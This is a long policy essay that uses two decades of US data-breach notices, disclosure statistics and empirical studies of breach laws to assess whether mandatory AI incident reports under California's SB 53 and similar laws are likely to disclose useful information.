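# Vague data-breach notices as evidence on whether mandatory AI incident reports would disclose anything useful

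## What breach notices and AI incident reports are

A breach notice is the letter or message that a company must send to people after an outsider has obtained their personal data. Every US state requires one, and California has done so since 2003. An AI incident report is a document that the developer or provider of an AI system must send to a public authority after a harmful or dangerous event involving that system. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws requiring these reports since 2024.

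Laws requiring breach notices and AI incident reports both make a company describe its own accident because the company knows the most about it. Companies have been sending breach notices for more than twenty years, and much of that record is discouraging. Most notices now leave out how the breach happened. The share was 70% in 2025, according to the *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) from the Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit that helps victims of identity fraud. If AI developers follow the same pattern, their reports will meet every legal requirement and tell readers very little.

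Sunrise Company (2026), of Palm Desert, California, sent a typical notice on July 28, now in the California attorney general's public online file. Sunrise wrote that it had "recently" detected suspicious activity, that an unauthorized actor had entered its network on April 23 and taken "certain files", and that a review had found the recipient's information among files the intruder may have seen or copied. It said it knew of no misuse and was reviewing its policies, procedures and staff training. It offered two years of free credit monitoring and included several pages of advice on fraud alerts and credit freezes.

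Sunrise did not say in its letter how the intruder got in, how many people the theft affected, what day the company noticed, or what it had repaired, if anything. It also did not mention ransomware. According to *Akira Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 13 Gigabytes of Data*, a post about the case by the law firm Emery Reddy, Akira claimed responsibility. Akira is a group that steals files and demands payment, often threatening to publish them. A criminal group's claim proves little, but a customer who had only the letter would not know about it.

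### The four parts of a disclosure duty

Any law that forces a company to disclose something has to settle four matters: the trigger (the legal definition of the events that count), the recipient, the deadline, and the required content. Legislators can be strict about one of these and lax about another, which is roughly what happened in California. GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reprints the state's current breach statute in full.

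The statute requires notice when someone acquires computerized personal information without authorization. Personal information means a username with its password, or a person's name together with, for example, a Social Security number, a medical record, or a bank account number with its access code. Encrypted data counts only if the intruder also took the key. Because the duty depends on the type of data, a company doesn't have to give notice under this statute if a thief copies its source code but no personal records, however bad its security was.

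A California breach notice goes mainly to the residents whose data the intruder took. If a company must notify more than 500 residents, it must also send the attorney general "a single sample copy" of the notice, so the attorney general learns no more from it than the residents do. The attorney general then posts the copy online. On December 4, 2026, the fifty newest entries in the California Attorney General's *Search Data Security Breaches* went back only to November 12.

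Some other states ask for a separate document for the authority. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Sample Letter to Attorney General* has blanks for the number of residents affected and for every party involved. Maine uses a web form, but filers do not always answer it fully. In a May 2026 entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), a Vermont law firm described its breach only as "Other" and gave no number of people affected.

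Until January 2026, California required companies to notify people in "the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". The deadline is now 30 calendar days from discovery, with extra time if the police need it or if the company is still working out the scope of the breach. The attorney general's copy is due 15 days after the letters go out. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) found that under 10% of the year's breaches with known dates would have met the 30-day standard, and that the most common delay was 91 to 180 days. Sunrise's letter is dated 96 days after the intrusion, but readers can't tell whether it was late because the deadline runs from discovery and the letter doesn't say when Sunrise discovered the breach.

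A notice must have five fixed headings, from "What Happened?" to "For More Information", and a short list of facts beneath them, including the types of data, the date of the breach, any delay requested by the police, and "a general description of the breach incident". The company must give the general description only if it can determine it by the time it sends the notice, and it may choose whether to describe what it has done since to protect people. The state's own model letter for public agencies, the California Department of Technology's *Sample Breach Notice* (2020), similarly includes an instruction to describe what happened "in general terms". The Sunrise letter includes everything on the statutory list and offers twice the required twelve months of identity protection, but it doesn't explain how the thief got in.

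### How US breach law spread

The California law began with a breach in 2002, when hackers got into the state controller's payroll database. The database held personal and financial details of thousands of state employees, including legislators. According to the law firm Littler, the breach went unreported for several weeks after it was detected. The governor approved the California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002) that September, and it took effect on July 1, 2003.

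Other states followed after a scandal in 2005 at ChoicePoint, a company that collected and sold personal data. Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015) reports that the scandal affected 163,000 consumers and that 22 states passed breach laws in 2005. Most of the new statutes copied California's, according to Bingisser's *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* (2008). South Dakota and Alabama were the last states to pass breach laws, enacting them a week apart in March 2018, according to McDonald Hopkins' *50 out of 50*. The National Association of Attorneys General's web page *Data Breaches* records that the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands also have such laws.

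The California law that those states took as their model was designed mostly to make sure that people received a notice. It specified what triggered a notice, who had to receive it and a loose deadline, but not what the notice had to say. California added content rules and the filing to the attorney general only in 2011, according to *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. In 2025 the legislature tightened the deadline but left the content rules unchanged.

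### Who must report AI incidents

The AI reporting duties have the same four parts, but the reports go to a public authority instead of the customer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a frontier developer (a company training AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes a confidential portal for these reports, which the public can also use. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of the reportable event, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" within two to fifteen days,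 depending on the harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). These laws are very recent. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, its reports are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES's first yearly summary, which will be anonymized and aggregated, will not come before January 2027. Outsiders therefore have no body of AI incident reports to judge, so a forecast has to rely on older reporting laws.

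### Useful to whom

A report is useful if a particular reader can learn what they need from it and act on it. Readers' needs differ a good deal, so calling a report vague means little without specifying the reader.

An affected person needs to know what to do. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 446 (Hurtado)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that set the 30-day deadline, says the whole statute is meant to let people who learn of a breach change passwords, watch their accounts or freeze their credit. The Sunrise letter isn't bad by that measure, since it tells each recipient which of their own details were in the files and whom to call. The Identity Theft Resource Center is more critical, arguing that people who don't know how an attack happened cannot assess their own risk. That seems right for only some breaches. Someone whose password was stolen should change it everywhere they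 have used it, but someone whose Social Security number was stolen should freeze their credit however the thief got it.

An early, sketchy report can be enough for a regulator to decide whether to intervene, provided it shows how serious the event is and whether it is still going on. A regulator with the power to ask questions can get the rest later. The findings at the start of SB 53 are about this use of reports. Timely reports are supposed to let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively".

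The cause of an incident matters most to other developers, or to other companies in the case of a breach, because they want to know what to fix. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 446 (Hurtado)* (2025) has a one-sentence account of the ransomware attack on the payment processor Change Healthcare, the largest health data breach on record. The attackers came in through a system that had a single password and no second login check. A security manager at another company could act on that account the same afternoon, but could do nothing after learning only that an unauthorized actor acquired certain files.

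Researchers and the public want to know what is going wrong and how often, so they need comparable reports more than detailed ones. The word "Other" on the Maine form may not harm the firm's clients, if their letters were clear, but it spoils a count of causes. AI already has public incident databases, built from news coverage and voluntary submissions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes them as good enough for sorting events into broad classes and spotting trends, but lacking the activity logs and system details an investigator would need to find a cause. Counts from these databases are also unreliable. Sidhu and colleagues point out that databases with different definitions of an incident capture different events, and some include near misses while others leave them out.

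Across these readers, a fully useful report answers five questions:

1. **What happened?** The event and its dates, in enough detail to tell it apart from others of its kind.
2. **Why did it happen?** In a breach this includes the attack vector, meaning the way in, such as a phishing email or a stolen password. It also includes the root cause, the underlying fault without which the incident would not have happened.
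3. **How much harm did it do?** How many people it affected, how badly, and whether the harm has stopped.
4. **What has the company changed?** A specific repair, as opposed to a promise to review procedures.
5. **Could it happen again?** At the same company, or at others that use the same technology.

No reader needs all five answers, and an affected person may need only parts of two. Sunrise outlined what happened and told each recipient which of their data was involved. It gave no useful information about the cause, the total harm, the repairs or the chance of a repeat.

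### The inference from breach notices to AI reports

Few authors argue directly from breach letters to AI incident reports, but the thought is a natural one. Somebody who expects AI reports to be empty because breach notices are has to hold something like the following:

- **P1.** Most breach notices are vague, above all about how the breach happened.
- **P2.** A notice that is vague in this way is of little use to its readers.
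- **P3.** Notices are vague because companies describing their own failures write as little as the law allows, and not because of something peculiar to breach law.
- **P4.** AI laws allow developers to write as little, and give the authorities who receive the reports no better means of getting more.
- **P5.** An AI incident resembles a data breach in whatever shapes a report: what the company knows by the deadline, who might sue over it, and how much of the explanation is a trade secret.
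- **Conclusion.** AI incident reports will comply with the law and be of little use to their readers.

P1 can be settled by counting. P2 is easy to overlook, and it depends on the reader. A letter that leads people to freeze their credit serves the California committee's purpose, regardless of what it leaves out.

The argument depends mostly on P3, because without it the vagueness of breach letters would not be evidence about AI incident reports. There are already reasons to doubt that P3 is a complete explanation. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center, nearly every breached organization in 2020 still explained clearly how the breach had happened, although every state already had a breach-notice law. Companies presumably wanted to say little then too, so something else must have changed. The letter that Sunrise Company prepared for Massachusetts residents is also less detailed than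 its California letter because, the company wrote, Massachusetts law prevented it from providing further details about the nature of the event. P3 would also be weakened if companies wrote detailed and candid reports under other mandatory reporting regimes.

P4 and P5 are about AI. People can check P4 now by reading the statutes, but P5 is harder to check. A company whose database was stolen can usually work out eventually how the thief got in, but the developer of a model that misbehaved may not know why it did so, in which case a report with little detail could be honest.

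The public could also learn little from AI incident reports, even specific and well-written ones, if the triggers in AI laws are so narrow that developers almost never have to file.

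## The case that a reporting duty yields forms without content

The general argument for pessimism about disclosure duties predates any AI law. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at the universities of Chicago and Michigan, made it in the article *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They surveyed laws that require businesses or professionals to give people information, such as the terms of a mortgage or the risks of an operation, before they make a decision. They concluded that mandated disclosure may be both the most common and the least successful regulatory technique in American law.

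Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, companies then present them in a usable way, and readers understand them and act. Each step is difficult. Lawmakers tend to mandate disclosure after a scandal, because it costs the public budget little and hardly anyone opposes it. Companies then supply what the statute lists. Most readers skip the result because it is long, the subject is unfamiliar and they receive many other notices. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that plainer writing would help much, because the subject itself is complicated.

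Breach law fits this account fairly well. States rushed to copy California's statute after the ChoicePoint scandal, and notices have accumulated since. The Identity Theft Resource Center surveyed 1,040 consumers for its 2025 report, and 80% had received a breach notice in the previous year. Nearly 40% had received three to five. According to the center's *2021 Data Breach Report* (2022), fewer than 5% of recipients take the most effective protective step. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) cites a more favorable figure from a 2016 RAND survey, in which 62% of respondents accepted free credit monitoring.

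AI incident reports go to public officials whose job includes reading them, so inattentive readers are less of a worry. But a company that has to describe its own failure might still supply the listed items and explain little about what happened, largely regardless of who reads the report. Data-breach notices are the largest body of evidence on whether companies do this.

### What companies put in their letters

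Zou and colleagues studied letters to consumers. They downloaded all 548 notices that the Maryland attorney general had posted for the first half of 2018, removed duplicates and files with no consumer letter, and took a random half of the remaining 326. That left 161 letters. They used software to score reading difficulty and coded the content by hand.

The median letter was 1,575 words long and required a tenth-grade reading level, above the seventh to ninth grade usually advised for the general public. On a standard readability scale, 97% of the letters were "difficult" or "fairly difficult". In 70% of them, the company used words like "may" or "likely" that left recipients unsure whether the breach had affected them. In 40%, the company wrote that it had no evidence of misuse, which is weak reassurance because companies often can't see what a thief does with stolen data. Only 22 companies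 stated plainly that the incident had happened and which data it had exposed.

The letters contained advice, but it was hard to find. Companies recommended a median of eight protective actions and rarely explained which to take first. A credit freeze is one of the strongest protections against identity theft, but 73% of the letters first mentioned it in an appendix.

The headings in these letters are good evidence for the pessimistic view. Maryland doesn't require California's five headings, yet 100 of the 106 Maryland letters with headings followed California's wording and order. California also requires plain language, and Zou and colleagues judged that most of the letters would fail that test. So companies had adopted the part of California's rules that anyone can check at a glance and neglected the part that takes judgment to enforce. This is close to compliance in form, where a company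 meets every stated requirement of a disclosure law but tells the reader little.

Maryland's law required companies to list the types of data exposed and some useful contacts, but not the cause of the breach. Companies still gave a cause in 150 of the 161 letters, or 93%. Some of the causes were vague. 38 companies attributed the breach to "unauthorized access", and 11 of those did not indicate who the intruder was or what the intruder had accessed. But 33 named phishing, 19 named malware and 16 admitted to human error. Many companies in 2018 were therefore volunteering more than the minimum, which counts against the pessimistic case.

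Dates, which Maryland also left optional, appeared less often. About a third of the letters omitted the date of the breach, and about a third omitted the date of discovery. Without the date of the breach, nobody can work out what Bisogni, in an earlier study of 445 letters from 2014, calls "uninformed exposure time", the period in which a thief has someone's data and the person doesn't know. As Zou and colleagues summarize the study, Bisogni checked letters for required elements, clarity and tone, and found them inconsistent enough to recommend a single federal law.

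Jackson, Vanteeva and Fearon (2019), in *An Investigation of the Impact of Data Breach Severity on the Readability*, asked whether companies write less readable letters about more severe breaches. They collected letters from 2012 to 2015 from the attorneys general of five states and kept those signed by a manager, covering 512 incidents at 281 firms. They rated each breach's severity on a scale from 1 to about 10, based on the number of records, the type of data, the source of the breach and how the thief used the data. They measured the letters with a text-analysis program. Their regressions controlled for the firm's size, age and ownership, and for whether it had reported more than one breach.

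Letters about more severe breaches were longer, with longer words and more convoluted phrasing, and they contained fewer numbers and dates. All these effects were significant at the 1% level, but they differed a lot in size. Each extra point of severity lowered the score for numerical terms by about 1.5, against an average of 27.7. A letter about a breach rated 8 would therefore score lower than one about a breach rated 3 by roughly a quarter of the average. Over the same range, phrasing became only about 3% more complex, which few readers would notice.

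Jackson and colleagues suggest that managers may be obscuring bad news. The extra length could have a more innocent explanation, since a serious breach takes more explaining. But that doesn't explain the fewer numbers as well, because a large breach should give a company more dates and totals to report. If AI developers behave the same way, regulators will get the least precise reports about the most serious incidents.

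### How many notices give a cause

The Identity Theft Resource Center's count covers far more breaches in much less depth. The 70% of notices without a cause in 2025 were 2,324 out of 3,322 "compromises", the center's term for breaches plus accidental exposures and leaks. The share had been 65% in 2024, and the center's *2025 H1 Data Breach Report* (2025) put it at 69% for the first half of 2025 (1,191 of 1,732 notices). Insurance Journal (2026) quotes the center's verdict that "transparency is on life support". The center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026) reports that only 24% of notices in the first half of 2026 gave an attack vector, the lowest rate the center has recorded.

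Publicly traded companies are no more likely than other organizations to disclose how an attack happened. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2025), they reported 133 cyberattacks in 2024 and left out the attack vector in 99 of them, or 74%, compared with 69% for other organizations. Frontier developers are more like large listed companies than small businesses, so their money and good engineers don't guarantee fuller reports.

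The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found even less detail in notices from the same year. It gathered 8,019 filings from state attorneys general and the federal health department and grouped them into 4,080 separate breaches. It obtained at least one notification letter for 1,647 of those breaches, and companies mentioned a specific attack method, such as ransomware or phishing, in only 17% of these cases. Stock phrases were far more common, with "suspicious activity" appearing in 80% of cases and "security incident" in 68%.

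The gap between 17% and 30% has several likely sources:

- **Different material.** The Clearinghouse's 17% covers only breaches with a letter it could read. The center also draws on company announcements, news coverage and security researchers. If a company wrote a vague letter but admitted to ransomware in a press statement, the center could record a cause where the Clearinghouse would find none.
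- **Different definitions of a cause.** The center accepts any cause, including a misdirected email or a lost laptop, while the Clearinghouse was looking for attack methods. This explains only a little. Among cyberattacks alone, the center still found a vector in 28% of notices in the first half of 2025.
- **Different standards of detail.** The center has a single category for phishing and business email compromise, meaning the takeover or impersonation of a work email account. It put 251 breaches there in six months. The Clearinghouse found phishing in 105 letters in a whole year. A letter about an intruder in an employee's mailbox may count as an explanation under one scheme and as a generic statement under the other.
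- **Missing letters.** Massachusetts, Texas, Indiana and Oregon account for more than half of all the filings, and they publish summary tables instead of letters. Nobody outside those offices knows how good the letters behind more than 4,100 filings are, so 17% isn't a national rate.

The Clearinghouse also published a table of breach methods, which lists only 50% of the year's breaches as "unknown". Another 45% come under "hacking/malware". That label is accurate, but a security manager can't learn from it what to fix. An agency could publish such a table and appear to know the cause of half of all breaches, even though five letters in six lack a specific method. California's Office of Emergency Services could easily do the same in its yearly summary of AI incident reports.

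A breach at PowerSchool, which runs student records systems for thousands of school districts, shows that a company can complete its filings without making a false statement and still not disclose how many people were affected. Press reports in January 2025 put the number of students affected as high as 62 million, but the filings that the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse could find confirmed fewer than 900,000 people. PowerSchool had filed only for districts whose data sat on its own servers, most filings listed the number affected as unknown, and states often publish figures for their own residents alone. PowerSchool's website about the incident gave a timeline and answers to common questions but not the total.

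### Whether the decline is real

Taken at face value, the Identity Theft Resource Center's figures show that nearly all breach notices gave a cause in 2020, while 70% gave none in 2025. The start of the decline is suspiciously abrupt. The center's *Q3 2022 Data Breach Analysis* (2022) counts 16 cyberattack notices without a cause between January 2019 and September 2021, and then 617 in the next four quarters. Thousands of unconnected organizations don't usually change their habits that fast, so the center may have changed how it counted notices instead.

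Part of the apparent decline in disclosure since 2020 came from a change in how the Identity Theft Resource Center classified notices. Its report on 2021 had a category called "Other – not specified" and counted those notices as failing to reveal a cause. By that count, 607 notices in 2021 lacked a root cause, about a third of the total. The report described this as a rise of more than 190% since 2020, for which its table gives 209 such notices, or 19%. The center's *2022 Data Breach Report* (2023) renamed the category "Other" and counted those notices as giving a cause, which raised the share of 2020 notices with attack details to roughly 100%.

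The Identity Theft Resource Center also seems to have changed how it classifies vague notices. In its *2023 Annual Data Breach Report* (2024), cyberattacks listed under "Other" fall from 424 in 2021 to 17 in 2022, while those under "Not specified" rise from 110 to 698. The center probably put much the same kind of notice under "Other" until late 2021 and under "Not specified" afterwards.

The table below recombines the two groups, using the Identity Theft Resource Center's breakdowns for 2019 to 2024 and the first half of 2025. The last column counts every "Other" notice as unexplained, which overcounts them, since some of those companies must have given an unusual cause that fitted no category.

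| Period | Notices | No cause, by the center's current method | No cause, with "Other" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,278 | under 1% | 24% |
| 2020 | 1,107 | under 1% | 19% |
| 2021 | 1,859 | 7% | 32% |
| 2022 | 1,798 | 40% | 43% |
| 2023 | 3,202 | 45% | 53% |
| 2024 | 3,158 | 65% | 70% |
| First half of 2025 | 1,732 | 69% | 72% |

The combined count rises steeply over several years, with no sudden jump in late 2021. The center's claim that nearly every breached organization explained itself clearly in 2020 is too generous, since up to one in five may not have. But notices still became less clear. Even in the comparison least favorable to the pessimist, the share of unclear notices more than tripled, from 19% in 2020 to 65% in 2024.

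New filers can't be the main reason for this trend, though the mix of filers did change. Compromises at commercial banks rose from 30 in 2022 to 309 in 2023. But the combined share rose by at least 10 percentage points in every year from 2021 to 2024, whether the number of notices jumped (2021 and 2023) or barely moved (2022 and 2024).

A change in the mix of breaches explains part of the rise in 2024. Breaches caused by system and human error fell from 730 to 310 that year. Companies nearly always explain these, because describing the event, such as emailing a file to the wrong person, also gives its cause. Among cyberattacks alone, the share with no attack information rose from 58% to 70%. That 12-point rise is still large, though smaller than the 20-point rise in the center's overall figure.

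A rough check is also possible without the center's data. In Zou and colleagues' 2018 sample, phishing and malware alone account for 52 of the 161 letters, or 32%. The Clearinghouse's figure for 2025 is 17%, even though it also covers ransomware, software flaws and social engineering. The samples come from different sets of states, and nobody can repeat the Maryland study on 2025 letters because, according to the Clearinghouse, Maryland published none that year. Neither study measured a change over time, but the gap between their figures is consistent with the center's count.

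None of this conflicts with the poor marks that Zou and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues gave to letters from before the decline. A company can write that an employee fell for a phishing email but hedge about whether the reader's data was involved and leave the credit freeze to an appendix. It has then answered only one of the five questions that a useful report should answer. By the center's stricter measure, the share of notices that gave both an attack vector and a number of victims was 72% in 2019 and 60% in 2020. Four in ten notices therefore lacked at least one of these basic facts in 2020, a year the center counts as good.

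However, the Identity Theft Resource Center found that the share of notices with a victim count rose from 60% in 2020 to 79% in 2023, while the share stating a cause fell. If companies had generally moved toward minimal compliance, victim counts should have become less common too. Something seems to have made them reluctant to discuss causes in particular.

Very few companies seem to have sent a follow-up that named the missing cause. In January 2025 the center counted 2,065 notices from 2024 with no attack vector, and a year later its figure for 2024 was 2,049. Companies may have disclosed the cause in places the center doesn't revisit, such as court papers.

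### What the view predicts for AI reports

This reading of the breach record suggests that AI developers would file their reports and complete every field. They would give the cause only as a category, such as "unexpected model behavior" instead of the "unauthorized access" found in breach notices, and the remedy as a review of procedures. Reports on the most serious incidents would contain the fewest figures. Later updates would seldom add a specific cause, and the published summaries would look more informative than the reports they summarized.

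Regulators are more expert readers than consumers, but disclosures under US securities law offer partial evidence that expert readers alone don't make reports detailed. Since 2023, publicly traded companies have had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important enough to matter to investors. Professional analysts read those filings. The Identity Theft Resource Center cites an analysis by the law firm Paul Hastings in which disclosures rose by 60% and fewer than 10% of them detailed the incident's impact. Analysts can't order a company to answer questions, though, so the comparison applies only to an AI regulator that lacks that power or doesn't use it.

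The pessimist would also expect companies to leave some incidents unreported. Most state breach laws let the company decide whether an incident is risky enough to require a notice. After a 2020 attack, Blackbaud, a cloud provider for charities and schools, told more than 13,000 customers that they had lost data. The Identity Theft Resource Center found public notices from only 604 of them. Some of the others may have had no duty to notify because the stolen files held nothing that their state's law protects, but the center takes the gap as a sign that companies underreport. AI developers will likewise be the first to judge whether an event meets the legal definition.

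Nobody seems to have published this prediction explicitly about AI incident reports, so it is an inference from work on other subjects. The Identity Theft Resource Center, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, Zou and colleagues, and Jackson and colleagues all wrote about breaches. Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote mostly about consumers, patients and borrowers, years before any of the AI laws existed.

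The weakest point in this case is timing. California's breach law took effect in 2003, and even on the stricter count about four in five notices still included a cause in 2020, although most state laws didn't require one. If a reporting duty were enough by itself to produce empty reports, the notices should have become uninformative much sooner. A pessimist can answer that AI developers will use from the start the evasive phrases that breach lawyers have already developed. That is plausible, particularly if the same law firms draft both kinds of document, but the forecast then depends on what changed for companies after 2020 and whether AI developers face it too.

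## The case that breach laws worked although the letters are vague

A defender of breach laws can reply to the pessimistic case that what companies write in their letters is the wrong measure of whether the laws work. A company that must disclose every breach has a reason to prevent breaches, and customers, regulators and researchers can all act on the news without knowing how the thief got in.

Disclosure with very little content has worked elsewhere. Los Angeles County decided in 1997 to make restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. The grade doesn't tell a customer whether the kitchen lost points for rodent droppings or for unwashed hands. But *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) reports that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related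 illnesses.

Fung and colleagues, who study disclosure laws at Harvard, explain this as a cycle. Diners get information they want, in a form they can compare, when they are choosing where to eat. Some eat elsewhere, and managers notice the lost business and clean up. If any step fails, the law may achieve nothing. In *Full Disclosure*, a book about eighteen disclosure policies, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) add that lawmakers have to keep ahead of companies' efforts to find loopholes.

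A breach letter is less useful to customers than a restaurant grade. It arrives after the breach and has no score to compare with a competitor's. The company writes the letter itself, whereas an inspector awards the grade. Many recipients are patients or former employees who can't easily take their business elsewhere. The case for breach laws therefore depends heavily on what companies do to avoid having to send a letter.

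### Whether companies spend more on security

Security officers said early on that the laws had helped them. A UC Berkeley law clinic interviewed security chiefs in several industries, according to an announcement by TRUST, which co-funded the study (*CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws*, 2007). Schneier quotes the findings, which come from seven interviews, in *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (2007). The officers said the duty to notify had given them the authority to bring in access controls, audits and encryption. Some sent their staff news reports of breaches elsewhere with "lessons learned", and some organizations then patched the same weakness in their own systems.

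Seven interviews is a small sample, and security officers benefit from laws that make their work more important. Their account also gives some support to the pessimist, because an organization that learns of a breach elsewhere can patch the same weakness in its own systems only if it knows what the weakness was. This benefit should therefore shrink as notices stop giving causes.

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, measured what companies did instead of asking them. Web servers usually include their software version when they send a page, and the Internet Archive stores it with its copy of the page. Murciano-Goroff used these records to track the age of the server software at 213,810 firms, and compared firms based in California with firms elsewhere before and after California passed its law in 2002.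 Firms with older software were more likely to suffer a breach, so software age is some indication of a firm's security.

The law led Californian firms to run software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer. The software was about ten days newer on average, and about a month newer at the most heavily visited sites. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest. It may be an underestimate, because the law also covered companies in other states with Californian customers, and these must have included many of the comparison firms.

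Investors and finance departments also reacted to the laws. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* reports that shareholders demanded a lower return after states passed breach laws, and that firms became more likely to increase cybersecurity investment. The drop in demanded return was smaller for firms that had already acted on the risk. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* reports that firms held more cash after a law passed, which suggests they expected breaches to cost them more. Both papers' findings make sense if the laws made breaches more expensive and firms prepared for them.

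The usual explanation for such preparation is that a breached company loses customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this on Home Depot, a US home-improvement chain from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They used one large bank's data on debit-card sales at 302 stores over 20 weeks. Customers can leave Home Depot only if they have another store to go to, so the researchers compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, its main competitor, within three miles with the 114 that didn't. They found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales after the breach became public.

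This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The margin of error on sales is so wide that a 15% fall would still fit the data. The figures for store visits are more precise and make a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss of customers that was equal in both groups of stores.

Still, Home Depot doesn't seem to have expected to lose customers either. When it warned investors about the breach that September, it listed the costs of liabilities, litigation and repairs, but not lost sales. Companies may be spending on security mainly because they fear lawsuits and clean-up costs. That would be enough to support the case that breach laws worked, but it would also give companies a reason to leave details out of their letters.

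### Whether identity theft fell

The best-known evidence for breach laws comes from Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*. They estimate that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. States passed their laws at different times, which allowed the researchers to compare states that had a law with states that didn't have one yet. For each of the 50 states they used the number of identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in each half-year from 2002 to 2009, which makes 800 observations. In simplified form, the model in a working version of the paper is:

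log(complaints) = β × (law in force) + controls + state effect + period effect + error

The state effect removes permanent differences, such as Arizona always having more identity theft than Iowa. The period effect removes changes that hit the whole country at once. The controls include unemployment, income and complaints about other kinds of fraud. β is then the average change in a state's complaints after its law took effect. The estimate of β in the working version is −0.057, a fall of about 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%.

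The estimate would be misleading if states had passed laws because identity theft was getting worse. Romanosky and colleagues found that states with high rates of identity theft passed their laws no earlier and no faster than others. The laws might also have made people more aware of identity theft and so more likely to report it, which would hide part of any fall in the crime. The result held when the researchers controlled for how often local newspapers mentioned identity theft.

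The result is still fragile. The study's 2008 draft, which had fewer years of data, found "no statistically significant effect", as quoted in HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008). In the working version, using complaints per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm gives a fall of about 4%, which is only marginally significant. When the researchers looked at how long each law had been in force, they found a clear drop at around twelve months but not at six or eighteen.

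The effect is also surprisingly large. The published abstract describes the 6.1% as a fall in breach-related identity theft, but the regressions in the working version use all reported identity theft, including theft from stolen wallets and mail. By the paper's figures, breaches cause at most about 35% of known cases. For the total to fall by 6%, breach-related theft would have to fall by about a sixth.

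Recipients of breach letters probably didn't do enough to produce the estimated effect. Fewer than 10% of the people affected by the ChoicePoint breach took the free credit monitoring, according to figures that Romanosky and colleagues cite, and in an FTC survey 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. In a 2008 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, 47% said they had used free or subsidized monitoring. The ChoicePoint figure is probably the better guide, since it isn't self-reported. Either companies' own precautions account for much of the effect, or the estimate is too high.

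If the effect is real, informative letters can't have caused it. Most state laws in those years specified little about what a letter had to contain, and Romanosky and colleagues cite evidence that very few letters even told people which of their data the breach had exposed. This is probably the strongest point in the defender's favor.

Later studies reached different results. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states passed laws, and no later decrease in the misuse of data. They call these results "precisely estimated nulls", meaning estimates close to zero with narrow margins of error. Other researchers, who also compared states that passed laws at different times, found fewer breaches. Counting breaches is a poor test because a breach law forces companies to reveal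 breaches they would once have hidden, so the recorded number can rise while the true number falls. But Greenwood and Vaaler also found no effect on identity theft reports, which don't have that problem. They suggest that the laws may have failed because too little information reached the public.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used FTC data up to 2020 to compare each state that adopted a law with a "synthetic" twin. The twin is a weighted average of states without the law, chosen so that its past identity theft reports closely match the real state's. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the law takes effect. This avoids a problem with the older method, which partly compares states that adopt a law later with states that already have one. That comparison can distort the result if a law's effect grows or fades. Kesari did a separate analysis for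 each of several parts of the laws.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Having a breach law at all | −5.6% |
| Company must notify the attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.6% |
| Company must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying people | −9.3% |
| Law covers encrypted data if the thief also took the key | −11.5% |
| Victims may sue | −3.4% |
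| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

The larger reductions come from rules about who must be told of a breach, how soon, and which breaches count, as a defender of breach laws would expect. None of these rules concerns what a letter has to explain.

The numbers should be treated with some caution, however, because Kesari's summary gives no margins of error and some synthetic states matched the real ones poorly. The analysis also leaves out California's original law, because there were too few earlier years of data to build a synthetic California. Kesari doesn't rely much on the figure for having a law at all, and says elsewhere in the article that there is little evidence that the basic duty to notify made a difference.

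The last row of the table shows that identity theft reports went up where companies have to disclose even low-risk breaches, so more disclosure may not always be better. Kesari's tentative explanation is that states that exempt low-risk breaches usually make a company investigate before it can claim the exemption, and some require it to send the results to the attorney general. That investigation might improve a company's security more than mailing another form letter would.

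Romanosky and colleagues' data ends in 2009 and Kesari's in 2020, so neither study covers the years in which most companies stopped explaining how breaches happened. The studies still suggest that a law can work without good letters, because earlier letters were bad in other ways.

### What regulators and public registers add

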